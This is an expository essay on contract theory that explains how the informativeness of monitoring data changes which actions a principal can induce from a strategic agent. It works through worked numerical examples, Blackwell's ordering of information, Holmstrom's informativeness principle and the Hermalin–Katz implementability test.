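# How added monitoring information changes what a principal can get a strategic agent to do

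## The principal, the agent and what it means to implement an outcome

In economics, a principal relies on an agent to act for it, as shareholders rely on their company's manager or a client relies on a lawyer. The principal and the agent want different things, and the principal rarely sees everything the agent does. Contract theory studies what the principal can still achieve when the agent knows the rules and responds to them in its own interest.

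The outcomes a principal can implement depend heavily on the principal's data, which might be a camera feed, a file of records or an auditor's report. Extra data can make some outcomes impossible to implement, although under certain conditions it only widens the principal's options or leaves them unchanged.

### What the principal does not know

Sometimes the principal cannot see what the agent does, such as how hard it works or how careful it is. This is hidden action, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The agent may do things that raise its own payoff but reduce the total payoff, according to *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize. In other cases the principal does not know what the agent is like, such as how able it is or how burdensome it finds the task. This is hidden type,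 and the associated problem is adverse selection.

Most real relationships have both. Roger Myerson modeled the combined case in 1982, and *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) restates and extends his model. The principal first announces a mechanism, a rule that fixes how it will respond to anything the agent reports. The agent, who knows its own type, then reports a type, honestly or not. The principal responds as the rule requires and recommends an action, and the agent chooses whether to follow it. The mechanism is incentive compatible if the agent can do no better than to report honestly and then follow the recommendation.

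Checking honesty and obedience separately isn't enough. Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, stress the "double deviation", in which the agent lies about its type and then also departs from the effort meant for the type it claimed. For example, a very able worker might take the contract written for a weaker colleague and then put in less effort than that contract calls for.

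### Signals and incentive constraints

A signal is any data the principal receives about the agent. A monitoring structure gives the probability of each signal for each action (or type). With a finite number of actions and signals, it is a table with a row for each action, a column for each signal, and probabilities that sum to 1 along each row.

Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, use such a table and keep it separate from the income that the agent's work produces. In older models, the result of the work both earns the principal money and provides the evidence about what the agent did. With the two separated, the data can vary while the job and its value stay fixed.

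Now suppose the principal promises a payment t(s) after each signal s. Write q(s|a) for the probability of signal s after action a, and c(a) for what the action costs the agent. If the agent cares only about its average pay minus its costs, it will choose action a when

Σ q(s|a)·t(s) − c(a) ≥ Σ q(s|a′)·t(s) − c(a′)

for every other action a′, where the sums run over all signals. These inequalities are the incentive constraints. Usually there is a participation constraint too: the agent must expect at least as much as it could get by walking away.

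If the agent does not mind risk and has enough money, the principal can rely on very large rewards and penalties and hardly needs monitoring. It can sell the agent the project for a fixed fee and let the agent keep the proceeds, which gives the agent every reason to choose well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this a franchise contract. Problems arise when the agent dislikes risk or has little to lose. A floor on the agent's pay is called limited liability. Pay normally has a ceiling too, because the principal's wealth is finite, and *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) builds this limit into the basic model.

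### Commitment and proof

So far we have assumed that the principal has commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a rule that one may later wish to break. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, considers a principal who must spend money to check whether the agent worked. If the agent is certain to work, a check would cost money and find no shirking, so a principal who has not committed to checking will skip it. But an agent who expects no check will shirk. There is therefore no equilibrium (no pair of strategies that are best replies to each other) in which the agent is certain to work. A contract that required the checks would solve this, but good checking is often random, and a court may struggle to tell whether the principal followed the agreed odds.

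Contracts also need verifiable data, meaning facts that a party can prove to a court or another enforcer. The principal may see the agent do something and still be unable to prove it, or may have been unable to describe it properly when the contract was written.

Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, add that courts act on the evidence people choose to present, so it matters who holds the documents. A contract can tie a bonus to a document that exists only if the agent worked, provided the agent holds it, because the agent will present it to collect the bonus. The bonus fails if only the principal holds the document, because presenting it would mean having to pay.

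Bull and Watson's general result applies when both parties know what happened. One party can receive more in situation A than in situation B only if it holds proof of A or the other party holds proof of B. So a principal's file that can prove shirking can support a bonus for work, because the principal will disclose it to avoid paying the bonus when the agent has shirked. A file that can prove only good work cannot support the bonus unless the agent has a copy. A strong power to compel disclosure would ease the problem, but they think such a power is typically infeasible.

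Holmstrom observes that employment contracts rarely mention monitoring data, and that employees often do not know what the data are. Firms use the data anyway, but concern for their reputation in the labour market prevents abuse.

### Live monitoring, stored logs and audits

Strausz distinguishes monitoring, which takes place while the agent acts, from auditing, which takes place afterwards. With a video camera, the principal can watch the screen live, or keep the recordings and decide later whether to review them. The recordings are a stored log, and the principal learns nothing from a log until somebody reads it. By the time the principal decides whether to have it read, they may have learned something else, such as whether the project succeeded. A supervisor watching live has to decide how closely to look without knowing that.

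Because an audit comes late, the principal can wait for the results before deciding whether to hold one. Holmstrom describes auditing only when results are sufficiently bad, or choosing cases at random. Either policy costs less than auditing every case and still yields information about the agent's action. If an audit reveals the action perfectly and penalties can be severe enough, an arbitrarily small chance of an audit is enough to get the agent to take the action the principal wants.

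*On Monitoring Timing in Hierarchies* (Cont, 2001) compares a supervisor with an auditor. The supervisor's signal arrives early enough for the contract to make the level of output depend on it, while the auditor's signal can be used to punish. Auditing works better when courts will enforce strong punishments.

Forms of monitoring also differ in how much of the data the agent sees. An agent who can see what a live observer has noticed may change course partway through, which is impossible when the check comes after the work is over. A recording or written audit report also provides evidence to show a court, which a supervisor's glance usually does not, though Bull and Watson point out that its use depends on who holds it and whether they want to show it.

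### The set of implementable outcomes

An outcome is what the agent does together with the payments or decisions that follow. It is implementable if the principal has some rule available under which the agent does best by playing its part. The available rules depend on the limits on pay, what the parties can prove, and whether the principal can commit. A principal that cannot commit can use only rules it would want to carry out when the time came, so its own behaviour must also be a best reply.

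Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example with three actions, which cost the agent 0, 1 and 2, and three observable results, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. (They call the results "outcomes"; here they are signals.) Payments of 0, 1 and 3 for the three results lead the agent to pick the middle action, and the principal nets 2 on average. Paying 3 for the best result and nothing otherwise leaves the agent indifferent between the two costlier actions. If the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favour, as the literature usually assumes, it takes the costliest action and the principal nets 3.5. The middle and costliest actions are therefore both implementable under the same monitoring structure.

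### Work or shirk

A smaller example shows the effect a change in the data can have. The agent either works, at a cost of 1, or shirks, at no cost. The principal sees only a log entry, which is good with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if the agent shirks, and is otherwise bad. Pay must be between 0 and 2, so the bonus for a good entry (pay after a good entry minus pay after a bad one) cannot exceed 2.

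Working raises the chance of the bonus by 0.4. For a bonus b, the incentive constraint is 0.8b − 1 ≥ 0.4b, or

b ≥ 1/(0.8 − 0.4) = 2.5.

The required bonus of 2.5 is over the limit, so work is not implementable. A fixed wage does not help, since the agent receives it with or without working. The principal cannot get the agent to work half the time either, because an agent willing to mix must be indifferent between working and not working, and that also requires a bonus of 2.5. A fine of 0.5 after a bad record and a payment of 2 after a good one would induce work, but the floor on pay rules out the fine.

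The ceiling matters just as much, because without it the principal could pay 2.5 and get work even with this poor log. Under a test that Dütting and colleagues take from Hermalin and Katz's *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (1991), when pay has a floor but no ceiling, the principal can implement an action unless some mix of other actions produces the same signals with the same probabilities at a lower cost. In a much richer model of hidden action, Castro-Pires and colleagues similarly find that the principal can implement any pattern of conduct when there is no cap on pay, but not when the cap is low enough.

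Suppose the principal has a better log, in which a good record appears with probability 0.9 after work and 0.1 after shirking. The required bonus falls to 1/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.25, and work becomes implementable.

The old log is the new one with noise added. Relabeling 15% of the good records as bad and 35% of the bad records as good returns the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.4.

The frequency of checks works in much the same way. In Strausz's version, an agent who works always passes a check and one who shirks always fails, so the bonus must be at least the cost of effort divided by the probability of a check. If effort costs 1 and the bonus cannot exceed 2, the principal has to check at least half the time.

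### Losing outcomes and losing payoff

With the poor log, the principal can implement only shirking, at any average pay from 0 to 2. With the better log, it can still implement all of those outcomes, and it can also implement work at any average pay from 1.125 to 1.875.

We can ask whether any such change removes an outcome from the set and, separately, whether it lowers the principal's best payoff, meaning the highest payoff it would get from any outcome in the set. Hermalin and Katz make a related distinction between the actions a principal can induce and the cost of inducing a given action.

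A third log shows why the distinction is useful. Suppose good records appear with probability 0.8 after work and 0.2 after shirking. The bonus must then be about 1.67, which is within the limit, so work is implementable. Average pay is at least 1.33. If work is worth 1.2 to the principal and shirking is worth nothing, the principal could get the agent to work but would lose money by doing so. With the 0.9 and 0.1 log, the same work costs 1.125, and the principal makes a small profit.

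The same actions are possible under these two logs, so a comparison of actions alone would show no difference between them. If outcomes include pay, then, leaving aside the cost of the data, the principal's best payoff can fall only if some outcome can no longer be implemented. Losing an outcome doesn't always lower the best payoff, because the principal may never have wanted that outcome.

Babichenko and colleagues use "implement" more narrowly. In their sense, a monitoring structure implements an action and a payment only if both result when the principal chooses the contract that is best for itself. They show that if the agent is risk-neutral, a planner who chooses the monitoring structure can bring about any feasible split of the gains that leaves neither side with a negative payoff and gives the principal at least what it could earn by paying for the cheapest productive action.

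On that usage, better data remove outcomes quite easily. If work is valuable enough, moving from the 0.8 and 0.2 log to the 0.9 and 0.1 log cuts the agent's average pay from 1.33 to 1.125, and the old bargain no longer occurs. The principal could still offer it, so no outcome is lost in the wider sense of "implementable", although the agent has good reason to object to the lower pay.

In all of these comparisons, the sharper log was at least as good for the principal. In *Models of agency problems*, Jiang mentions in passing a simple reason to expect this: an additional signal never has negative value, because one can always ignore it. Can an outcome ever be implementable with the poorer log but not with the richer one?

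## Why more data cannot hurt a principal who can commit

More data cannot hurt a principal that can commit to its rule, provided a few other conditions hold. The principal can then reduce the richer log to the poorer one, so it can still implement everything it could before.

Jiang argued that more data cannot hurt a principal who can commit, because the principal can always ignore an extra signal. This argument holds when the new data are added to the old. Often, though, a new log replaces the old one, so the principal has to reconstruct the old log from the new one. Whether it can do so depends on how informative the new log is relative to the old.

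### Blackwell's order

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) ranks sources of data by how useful they are to a statistician who observes data, chooses an action, and suffers a loss that depends on the true state of the world. One source is more informative than another if, in every such problem, the statistician can use it to achieve any pattern of average losses that the other source makes possible.

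Nobody can compare two sources on every possible problem, but we can check more directly whether one is a garbling of the other, meaning that we can produce it by adding noise to the other. Blackwell proved that a source is at least as informative as any garbling of it. Early proofs of the converse, that a less informative source must be a garbling of the more informative one, covered only special cases such as problems with two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed the remaining restriction to finitely many possible observations.

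When the principal oversees an agent, the agent's actions take the place of the states. Write f(x|a) for the probability of record x in the new log after action a, and q(s|a), as before, for the probability of signal s in the old one. The old log is a garbling of the new one if there are fixed probabilities k(s|x) of relabeling record x as signal s such that

q(s|a) = Σ f(x|a)·k(s|x)

for every action and every old signal, where the sum runs over the new records. The relabeling can depend on the record but not on the action, which the principal does not know.

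The relabeling in the work-or-shirk example fits this definition. It turns 85% of good records and 35% of bad ones into "good" reports. The probability of a "good" report is therefore 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8 if the agent works and 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.4 if the agent shirks.

Many pairs of logs can't be ranked, because neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose a lenient log always shows a good record when the agent works and shows one half the time when it shirks, while a strict log shows a good record half the time when the agent works and never when it shirks. If effort costs 1 and pay must lie between 0 and 2, getting the agent to work requires the full bonus of 2 under either log, so average pay is 2 with the lenient log and 1 with the strict one. An agent who could earn a net 0.5 elsewhere would accept this contract under the lenient log but refuse it under the strict one.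 A principal who replaces the lenient log with the strict one can therefore no longer hire this agent and get it to work. A principal who keeps both logs loses nothing, because discarding one of them is a garbling of the pair.

### Rebuilding the old incentives

A principal who can commit to garbling the richer data can reproduce the agent's original incentives as well as the original signal. Blackwell's theorem alone does not establish this, because a statistician's plans do not affect the state of the world, whereas the agent chooses its action with the principal's rule in mind.

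Take any payment rule t that the principal could have used with the old log. With the new log, the principal announces that it will read record x, draw an old-style signal s with probability k(s|x), and pay t(s). An agent who takes action a then expects

Σ f(x|a) [Σ k(s|x)·t(s)] = Σ q(s|a)·t(s),

where the outer sum on the left runs over the new records and the other sums run over the old signals. The right-hand side is what the agent expected under the old log. Since this is true for every action, every incentive constraint is the same as before, and so is the participation constraint. The action that used to be best for the agent is still best.

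The possible payments are the same as in the old rule, so they stay within the same floor and ceiling. Each action leads to the same payments with the same probabilities, so the agent's attitude to risk doesn't matter. The principal gets the same action at the same average cost, so its best payoff cannot fall unless it has to pay for the data.

If the ceiling on pay in the example rises from 2 to 3, the poor log is enough to get the agent to work, with a bonus of 2.5 and average pay of 2. With the better log, the principal can pay 2.5 with probability 0.85 after a good record and 0.35 after a bad one. An agent who works still expects to be paid 2, and one who shirks expects 1.

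The principal does not need a lottery. Paying a sure 2.125 after a good record and 0.875 after a bad one gives a risk-neutral agent the same average pay. If the agent dislikes risk, the principal can pay less. An agent whose utility is the square root of its pay values a sure 1.81 as highly as an 85% chance of 2.5, so the principal saves about 0.32 after each good record without changing the agent's incentives.

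*An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) showed that a principal can implement a given action at lower cost when monitoring is more informative. Frøystein Gjesdal had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid* (Chen, 2025) proves a version that covers which actions the principal can implement as well as their cost. Its model sets a minimum and maximum on pay, lets the agent randomize over actions, and allows the principal and agent to have any attitude to risk.

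Chen also shows that garbling is a stricter test than the principal needs. Suppose the agent can do a job properly, cut corners or do nothing. An inspector reports one of the two things the agent did not do, picked at random. Half the time, a log shows what the agent did, and otherwise it is blank. No garbling of the log can produce the inspector's report, because a blank entry may follow any action, so a report based on it would sometimes rule out what the agent did.

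Even so, the principal loses nothing by switching to the log. Suppose the principal used to pay 1 unless the report ruled out proper work. The agent then received 1 for working properly and 0.5 on average for anything else. With the log, paying 1 when the entry is blank or shows proper work gives the same averages. Chen proves that the principal can use the log to match every other payment rule based on the report too. When the agent has only two actions, Chen's test and Blackwell's coincide.

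The result extends to hidden types when the data arrive after the agent has reported its type. Chen finds that better data of this kind always help the principal if penalties are limited. Without such limits, the principal can generally get everything it wants even with poor data, so better data make no difference.

### What has to be true

The replication argument relies on five premises.

- The principal cannot escape its rule. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, assume a court that enforces the contract and penalizes either party for departing from it. If the principal could revise the payments after reading the better log, the agent would respond to the revised payments it expected, and the old incentives would be gone. Jacques Crémer's model of a principal who learns too much to carry out a threat is a case of this.

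- The agent learns nothing new that it can act on. An agent who can see the log as it fills up may discover halfway through that it has already lost its bonus, and stop working. A bonus that was large enough on average is no use at that point.

- The agent has the same actions available at the same cost. If it can doctor the new log, a rule that used to reward work may now reward tampering. Monitoring software that slows the agent down also causes trouble, because the old bonus may no longer cover the cost of working.

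- Nobody else acts on the data. The principal can ignore a log when it sets pay, but it cannot make a future employer ignore it. If the agent cares what that employer thinks, its incentives change even though its pay does not.

- The data arrive after the parties have signed the contract. Otherwise either of them may use the data to decide whether to sign, or on what terms.

Some of these are demanding. Garbling by lottery, for example, requires the principal to pay the bonus after 35% of bad records, which is as hard for a court to enforce as random checking. Paying the average avoids that problem but still requires the principal to pay 0.875 after every bad record. *The Value of Information in an Agency Model with Moral Hazard* (Silvers, 2006) discusses Kim's comparison of public information that arrives before the agent acts with the same information arriving afterwards. The principal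 prefers the information to arrive afterwards, because an agent who learns it early will adjust its effort.

### Data that arrive before the contract

Early data can make insurance impossible. Suppose a farmer's crop will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability, and the farmer's utility is the square root of income. Keeping the crop gives an average utility of 5, the same as a sure income of 25. A principal who does not mind risk can therefore buy the crop in advance for 25 and make an average profit of 25.

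Now suppose a perfectly reliable forecast comes out before they meet. If it is good, the farmer will not sell for less than 100. If it is bad, the crop is worth nothing. Either way the principal makes no profit, and ignoring the forecast does not help, because the farmer has seen it too. The contract now has to be acceptable to the farmer after each forecast, not just on average. If they had signed the contract before the forecast came out, the forecast would have done no harm.

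*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows that information can hurt people in a market if it arrives before they trade. Once they know which state of the world will occur, those who own the wrong goods for it are poorer, and it is too late for them to insure. Risk-averse people would therefore pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet, but they have no reason to do so after they have traded to the positions they want.

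Hirshleifer limits the claim to an economy in which people only exchange what they already have. If they also produce things, early news helps them invest in the right ones, and that gain may outweigh the lost insurance. The same goes for our farmer, who might use a forecast to decide what to plant.

Private information can also hurt the principal. Silvers studies a principal who does not know which of two monitoring structures it has, one more informative than the other, but receives a private hint before offering a contract. The offer reveals something about the hint. A principal with a favorable hint has to distort its contract so that one with an unfavorable hint would not want to copy it. More accurate hints make copying more tempting, and the principal loses more from the distortion.

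In Silvers's numerical example, improving the hint twice raises the principal's expected wage bill from 2,774.92 to 2,777.02 and then to 2,791.95. The total increase is only about 0.6%, but under the replication argument the wage bill should not rise at all. Better hints can still benefit the principal overall if they lead it to offer its more profitable contract more often.

If the principal signs the contract before the hint arrives, a sharper hint does no harm as long as the principal would have wanted the same action whatever it learned from a less precise one. Otherwise, a sharper hint can still leave the principal worse off, because after signing it has to announce what it has learned and nobody can check the announcement. The harm therefore comes partly from timing and partly from the principal's inability to commit. If the principal could commit to blurring its own hint, a sharper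 one could not hurt it.

None of this counts against having a more accurate log when both sides know how accurate it is. In Grossman and Hart's model, the principal also offers its contract after learning which monitoring structure it has, but the agent knows the structure too. The principal does better with the more informative structure.

### When the agent is indifferent

Replication keeps the agent's incentives the same, but incentives don't determine what an agent does when it is indifferent between two actions. The argument therefore needs the usual convention that an indifferent agent chooses the action the principal prefers. Babichenko and colleagues rely heavily on this convention, because the agent in their main construction is exactly indifferent between the action the planner wants and the productive action that takes the least effort. Without the convention, an agent that resents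 being watched might work when indifferent under the old log but shirk when indifferent under the new one. The principal would then lose an outcome it could get before, even though every payment and probability was the same.

A small raise usually solves the problem. With the better log, raising the bonus from 1.25 to 1.26 makes the agent strictly prefer to work and costs the principal an extra 0.009 on average. The principal can't do this if the required bonus is already at the ceiling. A raise also fails when the principal wants the agent to mix, say by inspecting half of all deliveries at random, because an agent that strictly preferred one action would never take the other. The convention therefore matters for outcomes at the limit of what is feasible and for mixed actions. An agent that strictly preferred its action under the old rule still does under the replicated one.

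### The agent's share

The replicated rule is often wasteful. In the example with a ceiling of 3, the principal pays 0.875 after a bad record only because it copies the old log. The principal could subtract 0.875 from both payments, leaving 1.25 after a good record and nothing after a bad one. The agent would still be willing to work, but its average pay would fall from 2 to 1.125.

Since effort costs 1, the agent's net gain, which economists call a rent, falls from 1 to 0.125. The rent exists because of limited liability, which means the principal cannot fine the agent after a bad record. It has to reward a good record instead, and a shirker would sometimes get that reward too. If a good record has probability p after work and r after shirking, the smallest rent that gets the agent to work is r/(p − r). This is zero if the log never shows a good record after shirking.

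Better data can also benefit the agent. Under the original ceiling of 2, the principal could not get the agent to work using the poor log, so it had no reason to pay anything. The better log makes work possible, and if the principal values that work at more than 1.125, the agent earns a rent of 0.125 instead of nothing.

In *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) find that the principal's savings from less noisy performance measurement vary a great deal. The best contract in their model works like a stock option. The agent gets nothing until measured performance passes a threshold and keeps everything above it. Less noise makes the option less valuable, so the agent's expected pay falls.

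Less noise can also weaken the agent's incentives. If effort is easy for the agent, the threshold is high, and the agent can pass it only by working and also being lucky. Reducing the noise makes that luck rarer, so the principal has to lower the threshold and loses some of what it saved. As effort becomes easier, the net saving shrinks towards zero, so a principal who has to pay for the extra precision could easily spend more on it than it saves.

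## Which additional data make new outcomes possible

A new signal has positive value to a committed principal if it makes a new action implementable or lowers the cost of implementing one that already was. Otherwise its value is zero, and the principal loses only what it spent on the data.

### The informativeness principle

Holmstrom's 1979 paper on moral hazard gave the standard answer on cost. The agent in the model dislikes risk and chooses an effort level a. Effort and luck together determine a result x, measured in money, and the principal also sees a signal y. Write f(x,y|a) for the probability of seeing x and y together after effort a, and f_a for the rate at which that probability changes as effort rises. Holmstrom shows that, wherever pay is not at its floor or ceiling, the best payment s(x,y) satisfies

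G′(x − s(x,y)) / U′(s(x,y)) = λ + μ · f_a(x,y|a) / f(x,y|a).

U′ is the agent's marginal utility of money, and G′ is the principal's. λ and μ measure how much the participation and incentive constraints reduce the principal's payoff. The left side rises with pay, so the agent should earn more when the right side is larger.

If μ were zero, the right side would be constant and pay would serve only to share risk. A principal who does not mind risk would then pay a flat wage, and the agent would have no reason to work. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive, so pay must also vary with f_a/f, the likelihood ratio. This is the percentage change in the probability of seeing x and y when the agent works slightly harder. Suppose a little more effort raises the chance of a good record from 0.80 to 0.82 and lowers the chance of a bad one from 0.20 to 0.18. These are changes of +2.5% and −10%, so the best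 contract cuts pay sharply after a bad record and raises it only slightly after a good one.

Holmstrom's *Lecture Slides* (2016) point out that the principal designed the contract and already knows which action the agent will choose. The principal therefore doesn't need the record to work out how hard the agent tried, although it can look that way. Pay has to respond to the record because the agent would otherwise choose a different action.

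The informativeness principle follows from the pay equation. A signal y has positive value if and only if the likelihood ratio changes with y for some given result x. It has no value if the probabilities can be written as

f(x,y|a) = g(x,y) · h(x,a),

which means that, once the principal knows x, the chance of any particular y no longer depends on effort. A coin toss fails the test, and so does a second copy of the accounts. But a signal can pass even if the agent has no influence over it. A poor harvest is weaker evidence of idleness if there was a flood, so a record of floods helps a landowner decide how much to pay farm workers.

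Holmstrom considers a repairman whose care affects how long a machine runs, though the machine can also stop because of a part the repairman does not look after. Suppose each part would last half a year on average if the other could not fail, and a fixed wage of 0.25 would be enough if the owner could see the repairman's care directly. If the owner knows only that the machine stopped after x years, Holmstrom's formulas give a best payment of 4x², which averages 0.5. If the owner also knows which part failed, the best payment is x² when it was the repairman's part and (x + 0.5)² when it was the other one. The average payment falls to 0.375 because the repairman bears less risk from a part outside their control.

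Even a very noisy signal can be worth using, although paying on it exposes the agent to extra risk. Holmstrom's proof starts with a contract based on x alone. For some result x, the principal then pays a little more when y is favorable and a little less when it is not, keeping average pay the same. Halving this gamble halves the gain in incentives but cuts the cost of the added risk to about a quarter, so a small enough gamble is always worthwhile. The principle does not establish how much the gamble is worth, and it may fail if the principal is restricted to simple contracts, such as pay that rises in a straight line with results.

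### When a mixture of shortcuts imitates the intended action

Holmstrom's principle concerns improvements to a contract that already works. Hermalin and Katz provide a test for whether any contract works at all. Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, states it for a principal who can set rewards and penalties as large as it likes. Action a is implementable unless there are probabilities m(a′) over the other actions such that

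Σ m(a′)·q(s|a′) = q(s|a) for every signal s, and Σ m(a′)·c(a′) < c(a).

Such a mixture earns the agent the same average pay as the intended action under every possible contract, and costs the agent less. More surprisingly, this is the only obstacle, so when no such mixture exists, some contract will always get the agent to take the intended action.

Suppose careful work costs the agent 2 and passes the principal's test with probability 0.5. Two shortcuts cost 1 each; one passes with probability 0.2 and the other with 0.8. The principal still wants careful work, because both shortcuts cause damage that appears only years later.

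An agent who tosses a coin between the shortcuts also passes half the time, at a cost of 1, so no pay scheme based on the test can get the agent to work carefully. With a bonus b for passing, careful work beats the 0.2 shortcut only if 0.3b ≥ 1, so b must be at least 3.33. It beats the 0.8 shortcut only if −0.3b ≥ 1, so passing would have to reduce the agent's pay by at least 3.33. No bonus meets both conditions, so at least one shortcut is always better for the agent than careful work, and the agent doesn't need to toss the coin.

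If the principal also sees a log entry that appears with probability 0.9 after careful work and 0.1 after either shortcut, it can ignore the test and pay a bonus B for the entry. Careful work is then the agent's best choice if 0.9B − 2 ≥ 0.1B − 1, so B must be at least 1.25. With B = 1.25 and a fixed wage of 0.875, average pay for careful work is 2, which equals its cost. If pay had no ceiling, a much less informative log would also work. For example, a bonus of 100 would be enough if the entry appeared with probability 0.51 after careful work and 0.50 after either shortcut.

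Sekiguchi derives a convenient rule from the implementability test. An action is implementable if it makes some signal more likely than every other action does, or less likely than every other action does. The log entry meets this condition, but passing the test does not, because careful work passes more often than one shortcut and less often than the other.

A log that detects only one of the shortcuts can also be enough, although the resulting contract is odd. Suppose the log entry appears with probability 0.9 after careful work and after the 0.8 shortcut, but only 0.1 after the 0.2 shortcut. No mixture of shortcuts then matches careful work on both the test and the log. To deter the 0.8 shortcut, the principal has to pay at least 3.33 more for failing the test than for passing it. To deter the 0.2 shortcut, it then has to add a bonus of at least 2.5 for the log entry.

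Few principals would want to reward failure, since an agent who could fail on purpose would then have a reason to do so. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) gives a stricter test for contracts in which pay never falls as results improve. Such a contract can implement an action unless some mixture of other actions costs the agent less and is at least as likely to reach every level of results. Under this restriction, the log that catches both shortcuts still works, but the one-sided log is useless here because the 0.8 shortcut produces the same log entries as careful work, passes more often and costs the agent less.

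A principal can also get careful work without collecting more data if the agent is averse to ambiguity and judges each action by the worst pay rule that might apply. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguous Contracts*, study a principal who leaves the agent unsure which rule applies. In our example, the principal could promise to pay 4 either for passing or for failing, without saying which. Careful work earns 2 on average under both rules, which covers its cost. Each shortcut earns only 0.8 on average under its worse rule, which is less than its cost of 1. But the agent can get around this by tossing a coin between the shortcuts, which earns 2 on average under either rule at a cost of 1. The ability to mix actions in this way always removes the advantage of ambiguity, as Dütting and colleagues prove, but it does not undermine the log entry.

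The example depends on the principal caring about something the test does not record. If the principal cared only about passing, careful work would be a waste, since the 0.8 shortcut passes more often and takes less effort. Sekiguchi proves a general version. When the principal's revenue depends only on the signals, an action is implementable if it would maximize the joint gain with a risk-neutral agent and is also the action the principal would choose if it could see everything. New data are therefore most likely to make new outcomes possible when the principal wants something its current signals don't record.

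In public works, a finished road may show little about how much of its budget somebody stole, but an audit of the spending can provide that information. In a randomized experiment on road projects in Indonesia, published in 2007, Benjamin Olken found that more auditing reduced corruption.

The same test applies to some problems of hidden type. Sekiguchi considers a regulator who sets terms for a monopoly without knowing its costs and sees a signal of those costs only after the monopoly has chosen its output. Pay can depend on both the monopoly's report and the later signal, so the regulator has to deter each type of firm from claiming to be another. This has the same mathematical form as deterring an agent from taking another action.

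### Ranking monitoring structures

Blackwell's order, which underlies the results of Gjesdal and of Grossman and Hart, leaves many pairs of monitoring structures unranked, so a principal choosing between two structures may need another way to compare them.

Kim's *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model* (1995) ranks more information systems by comparing only how widely the likelihood ratio varies. In the work-or-shirk logs, this ratio is a record's probability after shirking divided by its probability after work. With the poor log, it is 0.5 for a good record and 3 for a bad one. With the better log, it is 0.11 and 9. If the agent works, the ratio averages 1 under both logs, but it varies more under the better one. The principal can then deter shirking with less money by moving pay from records that strongly suggest shirking to records that strongly suggest work.

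As Chen describes it, this reasoning covered agents who choose a single level of effort, and it assumed that the principal only has to deter slightly lower effort. Chen's own ranking drops both assumptions. It considers every rule that gives the agent between 0 and 1 units of utility after each signal. Under a given monitoring structure, each rule produces a list of the agent's expected utility from each action. One structure ranks above another if it can produce every such list that the other can.

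If pay depends only on the test, the agent's expected utility from pay after careful work is halfway between its expected utilities after the two shortcuts, however the principal sets pay. If pay can also depend on the log entry, the principal can make that expected utility 0.9 after careful work and 0.1 after each shortcut, which is impossible with the test alone.

An equivalent condition is easier to calculate. If each action has a positive or negative weight, each signal has a weighted sum of its probabilities under those actions, and adding up the positive sums gives the structure's total. The better structure must have at least as high a total for every choice of weights. With a weight of 1 on careful work and −0.5 on each shortcut, the total is 0.8 for the log and 0 for the test result, whose probabilities are the same under careful work and the mixture of shortcuts.

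A structure that ranks higher in this sense lets the principal implement every action that the lower one does, at no greater cost. Chen proves the converse, that if a principal switches to a structure that does not rank at least as high as the old one, then under some costs and pay limits the principal can no longer implement an action that the old one allowed.

### Informative signals with no value

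A signal may be informative about the agent and still have zero value, meaning that the principal can do everything it could do before, at the same cost. A signal with negative value would leave the principal worse off even if the data were free. The replication argument rules out negative value for a committed principal, but Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, find that a signal can have zero value more often than Holmstrom's principle suggests.

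Holmstrom's proof considers only small changes in effort. This method, called the first-order approach, is valid only if an agent who does not want to work slightly less also does not want to do something completely different. Often the agent is tempted most by a very different action. Chaigneau and colleagues give the example of a manager who can run a sensible project well, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project.

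Suppose the sensible project succeeds with probability 0.9 if the manager works and 0.5 if the manager shirks, while the pet project succeeds with probability 0.4. Shirking is worth 1 to the manager and the pet project is worth 2. A bonus of 2.5 for success is enough to deter shirking, but deterring the pet project takes a bonus of 4. A record of hours in the office would be good evidence about shirking but not about the pet project, since a manager with a pet project also comes to the office. The bonus would therefore have to stay at 4 even with the record.

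An audit that shows which project the manager chose is more useful. The principal can then pay only for success on the sensible project, and a bonus of 2.5 is enough. Shirking is now the temptation that matters, so the record of hours becomes valuable. The value of a signal may therefore depend on what else the principal can see.

*The Generalized Informativeness Principle* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that a signal can be informative about every action the agent might prefer and still be of no use to the principal. In its example, the principal wants an action that costs the agent 1, and the agent has two free alternatives. Output is high with probability 1/2 after the costly action and 3/8 after either alternative. The principal also sees a signal, which is either 0 or 1. After the costly action, all four combinations of output and signal are equally likely. The first alternative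 lowers the probability of high output with signal 1 from 1/4 to 1/8, and the second does the same for high output with signal 0.

Paying more for high output with signal 1 would help deter the first alternative, but it would make the second more attractive by the same amount. Paying more for signal 0 would have the opposite effect. Since the agent dislikes risk, the cheapest contract ignores the signal and gives the agent a utility of 5 after high output and −3 after low output.

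This exception depends on an exact balance between the two temptations. If one is slightly harder to deter, the principal can gain by adjusting pay to discourage it more. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that such exact balances almost never arise by chance. Otherwise, a signal that is informative about every alternative has positive value unless the principal could get the action with a flat wage. I would therefore worry much less about this exception than about distant temptations, which need no such coincidence.

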